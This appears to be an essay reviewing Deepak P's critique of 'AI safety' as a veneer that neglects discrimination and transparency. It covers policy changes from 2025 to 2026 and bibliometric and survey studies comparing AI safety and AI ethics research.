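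The safety frameworks of leading AI companies also tend to omit discrimination rather than excuse it. A typical framework commits the company to safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, but most have no such trigger for discrimination. Silva and Oduro identified two exceptions. Nvidia sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee for mandatory review, and Cohere includes discriminatory outcomes among the harms of ordinary use. A company with no such trigger can release a biased model without breaking its own safety rules, but following those rules does not certify the model as fair.

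### What became of "safety" after 2024

Governments soon became somewhat less enthusiastic about the word "safety." President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and a further order in the Federal Register (2025) required officials to review every policy and regulation that had come from it. Deepak P had worried that safety would provide cover for neglecting social harm, but the revocation ended the order's safety tests along with its civil-rights and labour sections.

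Deepak P's argument has more support from the British institute's decision in February 2025 to change its name and drop bias from its focus. The institute's current *About us* page gives its mission as understanding "the risks posed by advanced AI". That June, the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Both institutes moved closer to the narrow programme he had described. But they also dropped the word "safety" from their names, and the label is less useful for making harmful products respectable if governments are abandoning it.

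The summits changed their names as well, to "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025 and "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi a year later. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026) records a New Delhi session at which the computer scientist Virginia Dignum argued, much as Deepak P had, that AI does harm because of the institutions and economic systems around it, and not simply because of flaws in a model. Sara Hooker, who runs an AI company, wanted developers to report what they had not tested instead of making general claims of safety. Another speaker, Wendy Hall, said that the international network of institutes now used "measurement" in place of "safety" for political reasons. However, this was one session at a very large event, and it did not bind any government.

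California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. This gives the public information that only the government received under Biden's order. But the law requires none of the disclosures Deepak P asked for: code and training data, the objectives built into a system, and the reasons for each decision. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so harm from a biased hiring program would not normally qualify.

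Europe's CE marking will test Deepak P's prediction more directly. On an AI system, the marking will indicate that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and providers of hiring and worker-management software will generally assess their own products. Those requirements include practices for detecting and correcting bias, so the marking should offer job applicants more than the empty label Deepak P imagined. But it will not show whether workers receive fair pay. From December 2027, Suber could put a valid CE marking on the program that assigns its drivers and keep taking the same share of Ravi's fares.

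## How the paper was received, and what studies of the research literature show

Nobody appears to have published a substantial reply to Deepak P's paper. Häggström later wrote about the same split between AI safety and AI ethics, as did Silva and Oduro, but neither work cites him. Lazar and Nelson's article in *Science* is a better-known critique of AI safety. Silva and Oduro cite it, as do Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, and the Australian National University's research portal listed 74 citations for it in August 2026, based on SciVal data. There is no comparable sign that Deepak P's paper has influenced the debate.

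*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) reports that governments and researchers now consider a focus on physical harm "necessary" but "not sufficient" for safe AI. The wording is close to Deepak P's title, but it is not a sign of his paper's influence, since the phrase is common and *Risk of What?* describes pressure from many directions.

The paper attracted some informal attention. The company Athina AI summarised it in a blog post as a worry that the focus on safety might be overshadowing transparency, social benefits and structural harm. This recasts Deepak P's argument as a more familiar one about what gets attention, which is separate from his warning about a veneer of safety.

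Several researchers have studied questions relevant to Deepak P's claims, mostly by counting papers and co-authors in the two research fields. He was writing about a policy programme, so their results can support or weaken his argument only indirectly.

### The growth of safety research

Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether the rise of AI safety research had brought more attention to the harm that AI does to Black people. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers, by title and abstract, from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Seven were large conferences on machine learning or language processing, and three were the ethics conferences on Deepak P's list (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). A second round of classification removed papers that treated safety or ethics as a side issue, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

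The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. That was slightly more than the 1,213 papers on ethics in 2025. But in 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit, safety made up only 1.5% of papers, and ethics at least three times that share. Deepak P was therefore right that governments had adopted a subject that was fairly minor at academic conferences.

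His description was soon outdated, because the safety share reached 4.0% in 2024. Political attention may have drawn researchers in, and so may the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Silva and Oduro do not try to separate the two effects.

Ethics papers almost quadrupled over the same period, from 318 to 1,213, while the total number of papers at the ten conferences roughly tripled. This counts against the view that safety crowded ethics out of academic publishing, although ethics might have grown faster without the competition.

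### Which harms the safety papers mention

Silva and Oduro also recorded whether each abstract mentioned, even in one sentence, any harm that AI causes to people or social groups. About 78% of ethics abstracts did, compared with 11% of safety abstracts, and the safety figure barely changed as the field grew.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions, so it is weaker support than it looks for the view that "safety" leaves out social harm. Silva and Oduro deliberately used the narrow meaning of safety found in AI companies' safety frameworks. Under their rules, research on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless its authors treat the bias mainly as a safety problem in frontier models. Karvonen and Marks's work on hiring bias, which used a technique from safety research to reduce discrimination, would probably count as ethics. Silva and Oduro also did not count catastrophic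 risk on its own as social harm, so a paper about preventing a deadly biological attack could be among the 89% of safety papers they counted as not mentioning social harm.

They acknowledge that the definitions matter and offer three checks they say are independent of these definitions. One is that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, but this figure does depend on the definitions, because the rules had already moved most research on racial bias out of the safety group.

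The papers' vocabulary and where they were published are better evidence. Only three of the 254 papers that focus on race described racial harm in the language of safety. FAccT, AIES and EAAMO published 55% of the 254, but only 2.5% of all the papers in the collection.

Silva and Oduro explain the pattern using the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as the whole of humanity. They conclude that researchers call a harm a "catastrophe" or a "bias" based on who suffers it, rather than how severe it is. Deepak P had instead stressed whether the harm was visible. Both explanations could be true, since people with little power may also struggle to get their injuries noticed, but counting words in abstracts cannot show which is correct.

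### Making AI visible

The data give less support to Deepak P's complaint that the AI safety debates neglected transparency. Interpretability is the largest topic among the safety papers, with 35% of the total. The complaint would therefore be a poor description of safety research, though it may be a fair criticism of some policy documents.

However, this research would rarely help the rejected job applicant in his main example learn why a system turned her down, because the researchers mostly want to understand how models work in general. Silva and Oduro classed explanations for affected people as an ethics topic, and it was the main topic of only 31 of the 4,226 ethics papers. The true number is probably higher, because they put some research on explaining models in a separate category for reliability.

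Silva and Oduro also found that safety researchers seldom used audits or evidence from systems in use:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

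The safety column resembles Deepak P's account of the policy programme, in which officials thought mainly of quality control and red teaming. But most machine-learning researchers use automated metrics whatever their subject, and even among ethics papers, fewer than 5% included an audit.

Few of the safety papers focused on catastrophe. Only 28, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, detecting scheming, testing for dangerous capabilities or reducing biological risk. This figure probably understates such work, because Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports.

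The classification is reasonably reliable for a project of this size. A second language model's labels for social harm matched the first's in 85% of cases. One of the researchers then reviewed 131 labels of various kinds on which the models differed, and judged the original model correct on 96. But both models classified papers from their abstracts alone, so a safety paper that discussed discrimination only in its main text would be counted as not discussing it.

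### How separate the two fields are

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered 3,555 papers, including preprints, published up to July 2025. About half came from the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, and half from safety research, including the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the ideas of both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed the 95.4% of papers that scored below 3 on both scales as "disengaged".

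They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a low score cannot show that anyone refused. Someone writing about how robots cope with unfamiliar surroundings may have had no reason to mention AI ethics.

The scores are also somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, and their agreement with the model was initially modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The values rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the two researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgments, but reading those reasons may have drawn them towards the model's view.

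Researchers in both fields are concerned about unreliable benchmarks, as well as transparency and governance. Among the 163 papers that were not disengaged, about three-quarters of those from each field dealt with what evidence a claim of safety requires. Some safety researchers therefore share the suspicion of a "safe" label held by critics like Deepak P. However, another language model identified these themes, and nobody independently checked its work.

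Papers that engaged with the other field also tended to mention discrimination without offering a remedy. Depending on the type of engagement, 42% to 50% raised discrimination or related harm as a risk, but only 18% to 25% worked on methods for fairness. Deepak P had made much the same complaint about policy documents. The pattern in these papers is suggestive at best, because the individual differences from disengaged papers were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

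Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, then linked authors who had worked together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure was 71.2% when they instead linked papers that shared authors.

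The word "community" may overstate how separate the two fields are. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% used both safety and ethics terms.

Roytburg and Miller also compared the real network with versions in which they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics". In the real network, a chain of five or fewer collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author. With shuffled labels, the figure was 21.5%, so the two groups are separated, but only moderately.

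They also emphasise that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of this dependence seems to come from the network's general shape.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that two arguments help keep safety and ethics research apart: that safety distracts from present harm, and that ethics researchers make demands, such as "justice", that engineers cannot easily turn into a design. The second objection applies only partly to Deepak P. His call for AI that serves the good of society is vague, but a developer would know how to begin publishing its code.

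### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

According to the distraction argument, warnings about extinction use up limited money, talent and public attention that could go towards addressing discrimination, surveillance or bad working conditions. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, quotes a well-known 2023 example, in which the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

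Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data give some support to Häggström's impression that such complaints come mostly from the ethics side. They classed 1.48% of ethics papers as being in "radical confrontation" with the other field, compared with 0.34% of safety papers. Open hostility is rare in both fields, at least in formal publications.

Häggström doubts the distraction argument partly because resources may not be fixed. If a newspaper always prints ten stories about AI each month, every story about extinction displaces another. But bias may get more space if public alarm persuades the editor to print twenty. He thinks the more important question may be whether the danger of extinction is real, because if it is, people need to discuss it even if that takes some resources from other causes.

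Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks makes people less concerned about immediate ones. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one in both the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, except for a control group that read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how great their impact would be.

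Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm. In the first experiment, they made people rate AI as more capable of causing such harm, by 0.18 points, although the evidence for this was weaker in the third experiment.

One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found a non-significant difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any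 reduction was probably small.

In the third experiment, participants in every group rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing the immediate ones. They rated the possible impact of the two about equally.

Hoes was more cautious than the article's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, went further, treating the distraction claim as simply false. The experiments do not justify that conclusion, because they measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines. This is evidence about public concern, but not about research grants, ministers' time or a company's decision to cut its ethics team.

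### Why this does not settle the question of the veneer

Deepak P's warning about a veneer of safety depends on people trusting safety claims, not on their being distracted from immediate harms. A personnel manager might consider biased hiring software a serious danger, and still think so after reading about extinction. Because she is concerned about bias, she chooses a program labeled "safe" over one without the label, wrongly assuming that somebody has tested it for bias. If Hoes and Gilardi are right that people remain worried about immediate harm, a misleading label could be worth more to the company that uses it.

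The label could also be harmless, since the manager might ignore it or ask what the testers had checked. Hoes and Gilardi showed their participants headlines, not labelled products, so their results are not evidence for either possibility.

Researchers could test Deepak P's claim about a veneer of safety directly by showing people the same description of a hiring program with or without a "safe" label, then asking whether they thought the program was fair, whether they would buy it and whether it needed an audit. Another group could see a label listing the harms the testers had examined. If the plain label made people think the program was fair and the detailed one did not, that would be good evidence for the claim, and regulators could address the problem fairly easily by requiring detailed labels.

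Silva and Oduro's collection includes papers on language models trained to avoid toxic text, on software that detects hate speech and on alignment training. In these papers, researchers found that such measures could harm racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Most users would not notice this harm, which comes from the tools meant to make AI safer. These findings support Deepak P's point that safety work can coexist with hidden discrimination, but they do not show that anyone tolerated the discrimination because a company had called its product safe.
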